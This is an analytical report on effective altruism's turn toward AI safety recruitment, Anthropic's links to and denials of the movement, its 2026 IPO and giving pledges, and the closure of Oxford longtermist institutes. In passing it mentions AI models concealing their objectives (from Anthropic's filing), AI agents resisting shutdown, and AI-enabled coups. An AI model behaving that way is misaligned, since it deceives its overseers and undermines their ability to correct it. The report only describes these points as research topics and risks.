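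The new programme includes videos, a podcast, headhunting and one-to-one advice. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) reports what leaders of AI safety organizations told staff about whom they would hire and how applicants could prepare. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* recommends recruiting as a career because an hour spent on it can produce many hours of direct work by others. It warns that the experience is of relatively little use outside AI safety.

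### Student groups

In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026), Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving describes a first-year student at Harvard who received a copy of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Harvard had no formal AI safety group then, but seven to ten people met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He joined them, went to workshops, later directed the Harvard AI Safety Team and eventually took a job at OpenAI. Another student joined the Harvard group through its AI safety reading group, made most of his close friends there, and went on to work at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab.

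Such groups have since gained separate institutions. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024, took over a mentoring programme for student organizers that had begun inside the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy, which had already passed its funding of effective altruism groups to the Centre, then handed most of its funding of AI safety groups to Kairos. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced the combined programme on 22 July. Students starting a group now had to seek support from either the Centre or Kairos, depending on the kind of group.

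Kairos grew quickly. By Kairos's count, Pathfinder went from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. Kairos's research mentoring programme received 6,000 applications in one 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and many applicants said that recent events in AI had prompted them to apply. Coefficient Giving committed $50 million to Kairos for two years. Still, in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) found groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. They started a Kairos-funded project to find students who could start more.

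It is harder to say how many of these groups replaced effective altruism groups. MacAskill wrote in October 2025 that the new groups were "often displacing" the older ones, but he gave no count and said he didn't know the details. The separation is incomplete. The effective altruism movement's main website advertises Kairos's *Pathfinder Fellowship* and lists "Direct/increased engagement with EA" among the ways the fellowship can have an impact.

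### The Centre for Effective Altruism stays general

Robinson had chosen the opposite course in August 2024. He wrote that effective altruism "is not AI safety" and "is not longtermism", and that the Centre would promote a way of thinking about how to help others instead of any single answer. He doubted that a campaign about one cause would ever reach people who begin by asking how to do more good with their careers. He also thought a community devoted purely to making AI safe would cope badly with questions it hadn't prepared for, such as whether AI systems can suffer.

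The Centre was less neutral than this suggests. At its main conferences in 2023, a third of the main-stage sessions covered issues common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% were about existential risk, 21% about global health and 15% about animals. Most of the Centre's money came from Open Philanthropy's team for catastrophic risks, and Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend that money on a conference purely about animal welfare. He wanted a wider range of funders. The Centre had also tried a conference on catastrophic risks in the San Francisco Bay Area, much as the 2023 working group had recommended.

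Robinson's chief of staff, Oscar Howie, replied to 80,000 Hours' announcement that the Centre's approach hadn't changed. He was sad to lose 80,000 Hours as a guide for the whole movement but thought it was applying the movement's principles by responding to new information. He expected the Centre to fill some of the gaps. A week later the Centre published a strategy for growing effective altruism. The two organizations responded differently to the same advances in AI, although the same team at Open Philanthropy funded both.

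### Is it wrong to recruit for one cause?

Students who ran effective altruism groups felt the change first. Noah Birnbaum, an organizer at the University of Chicago, said his group always encouraged people who finished its introductory course to apply for career advice from 80,000 Hours. He had already become uncomfortable presenting this as advice on every kind of career, because he knew how strongly the advisers leaned towards AI, and now he expected to stop. Nick Laing, another commenter, thought sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours would be "a bit of a bait and switch" if all of its advice led to AI.

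Neel Nanda thought the change was an improvement, because if the advisers had strong views about where people should end up, it was "far better to be honest about this" than to give "the mere appearance of openness". His point also addresses the complaint of the Microsoft organizer, whose listeners would have felt cheated because they learned only late on where they were being led.

But an adviser can have opinions and still be open-minded with a client. A commenter, Jason, compared careers advice with therapy, where professionals can keep their own views in the background without being dishonest. He thought the first decision was how much to listen to people and how much to steer them, and that 80,000 Hours had moved towards steering. Being open about that move is better than hiding it, but doesn't make it right.

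"The Soul of EA is in Trouble" (2025), an essay on the Forum, makes a deeper objection. Its author had always seen 80,000 Hours as a place to work out which problems matter most, and thought it was now in effect declaring that work finished. The essay argues that some AI safety projects could affect humanity's whole future while others hardly matter, and that a recruit who has never compared causes may not know how to tell them apart. It adds that organizations that soften their message to win allies can forget why they wanted them. The author had met impressive people who had completed an introductory AI safety course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about human extinction.

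Arden Koehler, who leads 80,000 Hours' website, answered that people always need an intermediate goal to aim at in order to do good. That's true, and a malaria charity doesn't constantly reconsider whether to work on malaria. But people had gone to 80,000 Hours to compare those goals. Rockwell, a commenter, wanted it to keep at least a small version of the old service and launch the AI work under another name, because newer careers charities couldn't easily replace thirteen years of reputation. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that there might still be a second website, but that the main one had to reflect how urgent the staff believed AI to be.

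The essay also responds to the argument from honesty, which it says assumes that the aim was always to get people into AI safety. If the aim was to get them to do the most good, then the discussion of other causes wasn't a disguise. Someone might have discovered a talent for helping animals, or found a mistake in the case for AI. This seems right about what the best groups were trying to do. It is less convincing as a description of the movement's outreach as a whole, because six of the eight people in Berger's working group thought much of that outreach understated its real motive.

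Starting with AI doesn't guarantee candour either. In *AI safety university organizing*, a guide based on the experience of 13 groups, one organizer recalls that their group at first played down catastrophic risks and presented itself as exploring AI's effects on society. Participants only gradually realized what else was involved. One regular, a physics professor, had come to learn about reducing bias in her research. Like the Microsoft employee who comes for the malaria charities, she came for one topic and encountered another, though in her case the two were more closely related.

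### MacAskill's third way

By October 2025 MacAskill thought the shift away from effective altruism had gone too far. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) rejected two attitudes he kept meeting: that effective altruism had done its job by discovering AI and could now fade away, and that it should return to global health and animals. He wanted effective altruism to take on the many problems of a world with AGI that "AI safety" doesn't normally cover, such as the welfare and rights of AI systems, coups carried out with AI, mass persuasion, and the governance of space. He suggested that at least 30% of the movement's teaching should deal with causes beyond its traditional ones.

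His main reason was that most of these other subjects were neglected. AI safety had fellowships, status, and some jobs that paid around $1 million a year including shares, while most of the others offered almost no way to start working on them. They also needed people willing to change their minds quickly, which he considered a strength of effective altruists. Because the changes would come so soon, he thought readers could agree without being longtermists, provided they had a common-sense concern for future generations.

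MacAskill thought Zabel's 2022 advice to recruit less through effective altruism and longtermism might have been right when she gave it, but that the FTX collapse and the AI boom had since pushed people too far in that direction. He also blamed a "PR mentality" that had taken hold after FTX, in which people asked what was good for the movement's brand instead of what was true. He had himself cited message tests in 2022 when he defended the word "longtermism", and he still saw nothing wrong with choosing words carefully. But he argued that effective altruism would be controversial whatever it did, so it might as well say what it believed.

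His argument about universities depends on timing. A typical group member is 20 and needs about three years to start contributing to AI safety, so someone who joined in 2025 would begin in 2028. If AGI came sooner, they would be too late to help with the technical work, but questions about rights and power would remain. He therefore thought the switch to AI safety groups was probably a mistake, at least in how far it went. He took seriously the main counterargument, that AI safety was booming and an effective altruism group would miss out on that growth. He proposed that universities have both kinds of group, with shared events.

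Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on the three-year figure. Kairos once estimated that its most promising recruits needed one to three years to become useful. It now estimates five to nine months, partly because people are dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to start sooner. Kairos counted only the top tenth of its research trainees and the top 30% or so of its student organizers, so the typical student may still need years, though student groups exist largely to find the exceptional ones.

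Laing objected that a movement can do a great deal of good without a steady supply of new ideas. His examples were GiveWell's $310 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy and an AI video by 80,000 Hours that had reached 7 million views. MacAskill answered that a movement with the wrong priorities could do much less good than it otherwise might, and that he expected the world to change too fast for the old priorities to remain right.

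### Do the two routes produce different people?

In 2022 MacAskill predicted that people who joined because AI might kill them would later make different choices from people who joined to protect the future. Recruitment directly into AI safety should make it possible to test this, but so far the data mostly cover how people entered the field, with little on what they believe or how long they stay.

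The best figures come from a 2023 survey that Bergal describes. Her team asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers. The respondents were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so.

| Influence | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
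| William MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 4% |
| MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers | 2% |
| The online AI safety course | 2% |

Effective altruism clearly supplied a large part of the field. But the survey predates most of the new recruitment, and Bergal's team, which had funded many of the field's programmes, ran it partly to evaluate its own grants. Chin and Rodskog cite the university figure to show the value of AI safety groups, but it combines different kinds of group, and some respondents must have meant effective altruism groups.

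Bergal also gives the histories of eight people. Four came through effective altruism or 80,000 Hours, and the other four started from a book, an AI safety group or an existing worry about AI. She chose all eight because she admires the work they do now, so their histories can't show which route loses more people.

MacAskill reports that effective altruists tend to be far more useful in AI safety than other people, but most of his examples are confidential. He instead quotes a list of prominent figures whom a colleague considers at least close to the movement. The list partly reflects who was in the field when few others took it seriously. It includes Yudkowsky, who was worrying about AI before effective altruism had a name, and Nanda, who has said he doesn't really think of himself as a longtermist.

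"The Soul of EA is in Trouble" gives a fictionalized account of a retreat held by a former effective altruism group that had taken a neutral name. Only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, where the author would once have expected 70%, and a talk on earning to give left attendees politely puzzled. That would be a real difference in values, but because the account is fictionalized, it is evidence only of the author's impression.

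The older route doesn't reliably produce longtermists either. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that effective altruists working across more than ten causes had lukewarm views of longtermism and tended to find AI risk less promising than some other causes. Those who went on to AI safety may well be keener on longtermism, but Hendrycks came through 80,000 Hours and rejects strong longtermism.

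There is a little more evidence about the work people choose. Kairos identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programmes, counting only organizations it considered committed to the mission. So at least some direct recruits end up at the same organizations as people from effective altruism. We don't know whether they would also go into AI welfare or the other subjects on MacAskill's list. He believes those subjects particularly suit effective altruists but offers no figures.

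Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how many people from each route leave. MacAskill feared that people who joined out of alarm would lose interest if AI progress slowed, which it hasn't. Kairos is now piloting Talent Commons, a database of people who have taken part in AI safety programmes or applied for jobs, and hopes to use it to track what the programmes achieve. If Kairos keeps tracking people after they quit, the data could make that comparison possible.

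## Anthropic's denials and its ties to effective altruism

Effective altruists have gone to work for AI companies as well as nonprofits, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has closer links to their movement than almost any other large company. Its leaders have nevertheless told journalists that they aren't effective altruists. Anthropic never presented itself as an effective altruist organization, so it had no old name to drop, unlike Open Philanthropy's longtermism team or the Longtermism Fund. This section examines whether its leaders' denials were accurate and whether the company moved away from the movement in other ways.

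### Money, people and belief

Three of the movement's largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, were early investors in Anthropic, as a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out (burner2, 2025, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*). The most embarrassing of these investments was the $500 million from Bankman-Fried's circle, but FTX's bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. The largest buyer in the first sale was an Abu Dhabi investment company. FTX had no stake left when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026.

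AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. This is consistent with his 2023 promise to put any gains from Anthropic back into philanthropy. But the nonprofit presumably has more to give away when Anthropic's share price rises, so the transfer doesn't remove the movement's financial interest in the company.

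The personal ties are closer. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to run its longtermist half. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, shared a house with Karnofsky while advising Open Philanthropy on technical questions. In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to help plan its safety strategy. The company didn't announce the hire, and Fortune (2025) reported it after he updated his LinkedIn profile.

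Joe Carlsmith followed in November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he had led the team that investigated when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he would help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He would work in the same area as Amanda Askell, a philosopher who was once married to William MacAskill.

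Effective altruism also had ties to Anthropic's governance through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of the company's board. According to burner2, the trustees in March 2025 were a former managing director of GiveWell, the head of a charity that GiveWell had long funded, and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

It's harder to tell what Anthropic's leaders believe. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, recalled in April 2025 that he and Dario had bonded as doctoral students over the idea of "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good". That is close to a definition of effective altruism, but it isn't longtermism. According to his sister, Dario admired GiveWell as early as 2007 or 2008, and GiveWell recommends charities that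 help the global poor.

Anthropic's own language is closer to longtermism. Its first company value is to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", and it has hired someone to lead work on the welfare of AI models. In the month Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith, speaking only for himself, described his old team's research as part of "the broader project of positively shaping the long-term future". Still, many people who have never heard of longtermism would say they want to benefit humanity in the long run.

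### What Anthropic's leaders told journalists

When *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism for a 2025 article, she replied, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism. I don't identify with that terminology." She said she had the impression it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything". Dario Amodei has also told interviewers that he isn't a member of the movement.

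Forum users soon found that the website for Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding to Karnofsky had included the sentence "We are both excited about effective altruism". Some commenters thought it unfair to quote a wedding website against anyone, while others replied that she had invited the comparison by talking to a journalist. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can be excited about an idea in 2017 and no longer identify with it in 2025. But she could have told *Wired* that, and instead she spoke as if she were only slightly familiar with the subject.

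burner2 accepted that the Amodeis were free to reject the label and that Anthropic had no duty to call itself an effective altruist company. The complaint was that they had given the impression there were no strong ties. In burner2's view this was dishonest, and it was also a bad sign, because people who were evasive about facts that anyone could look up might be evasive when more was at stake. They could simply have said that many people at Anthropic were motivated by the movement's principles.

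An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist gave the best-informed defence. The employee thought the company was "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though vastly less so than the movement's own organizations. The employee found the *Wired* quotations misleading in isolation and wouldn't have said them, but said it is hard to look good when a journalist picks out the worst thing you have said. The employee also noted that many of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are effective altruists.

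Anthropic's growth also supports its denials. By November 2026 it had 5,300 employees, and a company of that size need not share affiliations that its founders had in their twenties. Most new engineers could work there without anyone mentioning Peter Singer, which makes Askell's remark plausible as a description of daily life at the company. The growth offers less support for Daniela Amodei's statements, because burner2's evidence concerned the people in charge. Her claim that the term was "outdated" is the hardest to defend, since the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was one of her company's trustees.

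In a later magazine profile, she compared herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" without having a political affiliation. Some Forum users welcomed this answer as more accurate. Others thought Anthropic had changed its line only because so many people had laughed at her first answer. Both groups may be right. In the new answer she admitted sharing ideas with effective altruism but still denied being a member, which fits the evidence about the founders much better than her first answer did.

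Her attitude is common among people close to the movement. In TMTPost's *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？*, a Chinese conversation about the movement's influence on Silicon Valley, the technology journalist Afra says many of her friends seem to her very much like effective altruists but don't consider themselves part of the movement.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

During the argument over burner2's post, one commenter wrote that nobody cared about effective altruism except its members and a few critics acting in bad faith. Someone replied that people in the AI industry did care, and that they associated the movement with Bankman-Fried and with the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023. Events in Washington soon showed that the label could also do damage outside the industry.

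In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulation that suited it. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a national security risk. Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism had served to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

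The attacks intensified in mid-September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Altman and other industry leaders called for slower AI development. Trump dismissed their fears as a hoax, and the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks put organizations linked to effective altruism in what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Officials also ran a pro-AI meme campaign, and Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described effective altruists as its chosen enemy.

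The following week, a memo aimed more directly at Anthropic circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The adviser named both Amodeis among the people who built the movement's network and called their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot". The adviser also wrote that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living".

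The last of these charges targets longtermism. Open Philanthropy and the Longtermism Fund had dropped the word from their names about three years earlier, and the Amodeis had publicly disowned effective altruism. This did not protect Anthropic, because the memo relied on marriages, jobs and donations, not on what people called themselves. Denying the label could even make things worse by giving critics something to expose.

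It is unclear how much the label hurt the company. One senior official told Curi and Caputo that the White House had advised against a meeting between Trump and Dario Amodei because "Dario's a little too weird". The attacks came just before Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), when bad relations with the government could put investors off. Republicans weren't the only critics. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company called effective altruists' beliefs "crazy" and dangerous. The donor may have disliked Anthropic because it was a competitor, but the complaint shows that investors were using the label too.

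The most expensive dispute, the one with the Pentagon, arose because Anthropic refused particular military uses of its models. A company with no effective altruists on its staff would have angered the Pentagon by refusing the same things, but the effective altruist label let officials present the refusal as the doctrine of a strange sect. Forlini thinks opponents of regulation used the label in the same way against worries about AI in general. If so, it didn't obviously work, since a *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Investors weren't put off either, and Anthropic's listing valued it at a record $1.5 trillion.

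The philosopher Peter Singer defended the movement in October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He cited *The Economist* for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it, and pointed to $1.4 billion that GiveWell had directed to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. This answers the complaint about foreigners and shrimp well, but it has little bearing on AI, which was why officials had become interested in the movement.

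### The October 2026 filing

Anthropic had to file its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. The cover gives the company's legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and mentions neither effective altruism nor longtermism. It describes the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

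Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic writes that it wants to bring humanity safely into an era of "transformative AI". Open Philanthropy had used that phrase for years and put it in the name of its AI programme in 2025. This is evidence of a shared vocabulary, though by 2026 many people with no connection to the funder also used the phrase.

Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic had been about the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called the company's list of risks perhaps the wildest that any company had disclosed before going public. Over about 94 pages, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought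 the company had played the danger down "quite a lot" by mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound as much like a normal company as it could.

The readers were judging the warnings by different standards. The warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Whichever reader is right, Anthropic told investors about the danger without bringing in longtermist philosophy, as Neel Nanda and Scott Alexander had recommended in 2022.

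### Where the founders' money may go

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic. When the company was still expected to go public in the coming year, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the combined pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge was worth about $79 billion by the time of the filing and $112 billion at the offering price.

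That is about 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014, and more than four times Bankman-Fried's fortune at its reported peak. If the founders gave only a tenth of it to AI safety over ten years, the field would still receive more than $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving directed to all its causes combined in 2025.

Other money could follow, from the company and its staff as well as its founders.

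| Source | Approximate value | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable, with no recipients fixed |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion (5% of the company) | May support nonprofits or pay people directly, including workers affected by AI |
| Employees' gifts | Unknown | The company matches gifts of shares, but many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027 |
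| Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake | Undisclosed | Held by a nonprofit |

The founders have only promised to give the money away. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) quotes the filing's description of the pledge as a dedication to "philanthropic causes", which could mean almost anything. In January 2026, Dario Amodei explained it as a response to inequality, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and not as a way of protecting future generations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Effective altruist charity evaluators would be unlikely to choose that programme, though donating to it might improve relations with the White House.

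The movement's charities are nevertheless preparing for large donations. AsiaOne describes Coefficient Giving as well placed to direct them. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo expects some of the money to reach causes that other philanthropists neglect, such as helping wild animals, because so many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism. If she's right, AI safety may get a smaller share than people would expect from Anthropic's business.

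Technology executives' past giving is some reason for doubt. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AsiaOne that few of them had "actually managed to empty the safe". Effective altruists have also planned around a young donor's paper wealth before, with Bankman-Fried, though his fortune rested partly on a token his own company had created, while Anthropic's shares now trade publicly.

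Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from effective altruism in their statements, while the movement's charities have come to expect more of their money. The movement's donors helped fund Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, and from 2027 the company's founders and employees could provide much of the movement's funding.

### Critics who think the tie is too close

Émile Torres saw this prospect as the main reason to worry about the offering. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicted that the sale would send billions of dollars to a movement Torres considers a dangerous cult. The evidence for calling Anthropic an EA organization is that Dario Amodei was among the earliest effective altruists, which his place on the pledge list supports. But an early member doesn't make a company of thousands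 part of the movement, and the prediction about the money depends on choices the founders haven't announced.

The day after Anthropic's listing, Shultz (2026) wrote in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the company's newly rich employees included open effective altruists, some who were "hiding in plain sight" and some who were merely curious about the movement. Shultz may well be right about many of them, but the "hiding in plain sight" category is a problem because it lets a critic count someone's denial as a sign of membership.

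On the day of the listing, AI Frontiers published an attack by Williams, who argued that effective altruists had grown too close to AI companies to stop them, and too open to handing the future to AI. The second charge resembles Dan Hendrycks's argument about utilitarians in the same magazine. The White House's attack had been nearly the opposite, with Trump's allies accusing the movement of trying to hold AI back. The two accusations are compatible, because a movement can fund campaigns for regulation while its members own shares in a company that would have to obey it.

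In 2025, a Forum commenter had pointed out under burner2's post that people have a conflict of interest if they believe their allies hold a fortune in Anthropic shares and hope to receive some of it. They may go easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI, or shape their policy proposals to suit Anthropic. Even if they do neither, outsiders have reason to discount their advice, and Anthropic's rivals have reason to keep bringing up the conflict. The commenter suggested some kind of barrier between donors with Anthropic money and the people who choose grants.

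In autumn 2026, according to TMTPost, a researcher named Kevin Bass traced the funding of the model-testing group METR and argued that its assessments of Anthropic couldn't be independent because Moskovitz had backed both. Afra called this a conspiracy theory. She thought the funders were trying to keep AI from getting out of control, as they said. Bass's argument also needs correcting, since Moskovitz had given up his personal stake in Anthropic the year before. That is a better response to a charge of greed than to the commenter's worry, which applies just as much to charities hoping for donations. Afra had a broader concern, that a movement with so much money may stop discovering which problems are important and start deciding which ones other people consider important.

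### Anthropic's decisions

If Anthropic had truly separated from effective altruism, its decisions might show it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, similarly thinks the real test of the company's commitment to the public will come when keeping it becomes costly. Nobody has settled how to measure the benefit to humanity that Anthropic promises, so the company has considerable freedom to judge its own performance.

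Anthropic has shown that it will give up money for a principle. It refused the Pentagon's terms, which lost it government business and led to a long legal fight that it warned investors could cause "significant reputational harm". But opposition to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons is common among people who care only about those now alive, so the refusal isn't evidence of longtermism or of any other doctrine particular to effective altruists.

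The speed of AI development should be more revealing, since a strong longtermist would accept a very long delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Dario Amodei has called for the industry to slow down. But by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but won't slow down unless its competitors do. Its central business plan is to have AI do a growing share of the work of building better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. A company that cared only about revenue would refuse to slow down alone, but so might a longtermist who believed that a pause by Anthropic alone would let someone more reckless take the lead.

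## Longtermist research and its critics after 2022

Safety tests for AI models and courses on biosecurity are easy to defend without mentioning longtermism. Paying philosophers to work out how to divide up the resources of space is much harder to justify to someone who cares only about people alive now. Such research is therefore a good test of the repositioning, because it should have shrunk if funders had changed their reasons but continued under another name if they had changed only their vocabulary.

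By August 2025, longtermist research had lost both of its main centres at the University of Oxford, for reasons that had little to do with terminology.

### The Oxford closures

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The university said only that it regularly reviews its research structures, but Bostrom reported that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute.

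The freeze began about two years before FTX failed, so the scandal can't have caused it. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough describes a long quarrel over administration between the institute and the university. The university criticised staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments, and the faculty once ended up paying the monthly charges on a SIM card that the institute had bought for a guest. Staff measured bureaucracy in a unit they called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant into their account. Open Philanthropy, their biggest donor, asked the vice-chancellor to give them more autonomy, but the request was badly received.

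The faculty and the institute also disagreed about what research is for. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute, according to its former assistant director Niel Bowerman, valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Some of the trouble came from inside the institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas but said Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

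FTX's collapse may have made the institute harder to rescue. By June 2022 the institute's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level, and Bankman-Fried's plans for longtermist philanthropy had raised hopes that summer. Two months after his company collapsed, Émile Torres found a 1996 email in which Bostrom had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom published the email with an apology, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August 2023 the university concluded that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university later told him, when he asked, that the email had nothing to do with the closure. In a eulogy for the institute, Toby Ord called its closure "overdetermined", which seems right.

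Bostrom gave a happier explanation on his website, quoted in *barkbellowroar's quick takes*. He wrote that the institute had "basically served out its purpose", because its kind of work now had much broader support. AI safety does have that support. Former staff work at AI companies and in government, and the Centre for the Governance of AI began as part of the institute. Support has less obviously grown for the stranger subjects, such as how far a civilization could spread through the universe, although Anders Sandberg, who studied that question there, has since joined a new centre for long-term futures research.

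The Global Priorities Institute, which MacAskill had co-founded, closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason. It had done much of the academic philosophy behind longtermism, including papers on population ethics, tiny probabilities of enormous value, and whether longtermism makes sense in an infinite universe. It belonged to the same university as Bostrom's institute, but a second clash of cultures is a less satisfying explanation for its closure. Ough had cited it in November 2024 as the institute that survived the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy, because it was "less zany" and easier for academics to recognize as scholarship.

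barkbellowroar called the closure "a significant change post-FTX". It did come after FTX, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence of a connection. The institute's interests had broadened in any case. Elliott Thornley, for example, was writing about future generations and also about how to build AI agents that don't resist being shut down.

### Forethought and its donors

The nearest thing to a successor is Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford that is independent of the university. MacAskill founded it with Tom Davidson, Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. Its *Donate* page lists the two closed institutes and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team as efforts that inspired it and "no longer exist". Joe Carlsmith, Davidson and others had written reports for that team on when advanced AI might arrive, and Open Philanthropy had apparently merged it into the team that compares catastrophic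 risks.

MacAskill had run an earlier organization with almost the same name, which allows a before-and-after comparison. According to EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*, the old foundation had three main research areas in March 2022, and the first was longtermism. In the accounts of the foundation's parent charity for the year to June 2022, barkbellowroar found about £1.6 million that seemed to be marketing for *What We Owe the Future*. That is far below the $10 million figure in circulation, though the book came out after the accounting year ended.

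The foundation shut down in 2024. Its successor, Forethought, explained at launch that it had taken over the legal structure and kept the name after considering "like 500" others. Its stated mission, to research how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, doesn't mention longtermism. But Forethought tells donors that most "explicitly longtermist work" has tried to avoid catastrophe, and that reaching a future close to the best possible one might matter even more.

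The research changed along with the vocabulary. When a Forum user asked whether donating to Forethought would support research like the Global Priorities Institute's, barkbellowroar said it wouldn't, because Forethought had turned to AGI. Forethought has published papers on whether a small group could use AI to stage a coup, and whether AI that does its own research would improve explosively. Anyone who expects to be alive in ten years has reason to care about both. They have less reason to care about other subjects on Forethought's list, including the governance of space and "acausal trade", a kind of cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can reason about what the other will do.

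Forethought has had little trouble raising money. Two wealthy donors initially gave it enough to last until about March 2026. Its *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems* reports that it then raised $5.2 million in twelve months. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sets out 2026 budgets of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time-equivalent staff and $5.1 million for about 16. By November 2026, its *About us* page listed 14 people.

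However, the money doesn't come from Good Ventures, the field's largest donor. Coefficient Giving and Longview had both evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to other donors. A reader of Forethought's November 2025 appeal asked why Coefficient Giving hadn't filled the gap with Good Ventures' money. Forethought's director answered that Coefficient Giving remained keen, but that Good Ventures had recently confirmed that the group was "not a good fit" for its preferences. He couldn't speak to Good Ventures' reasons.

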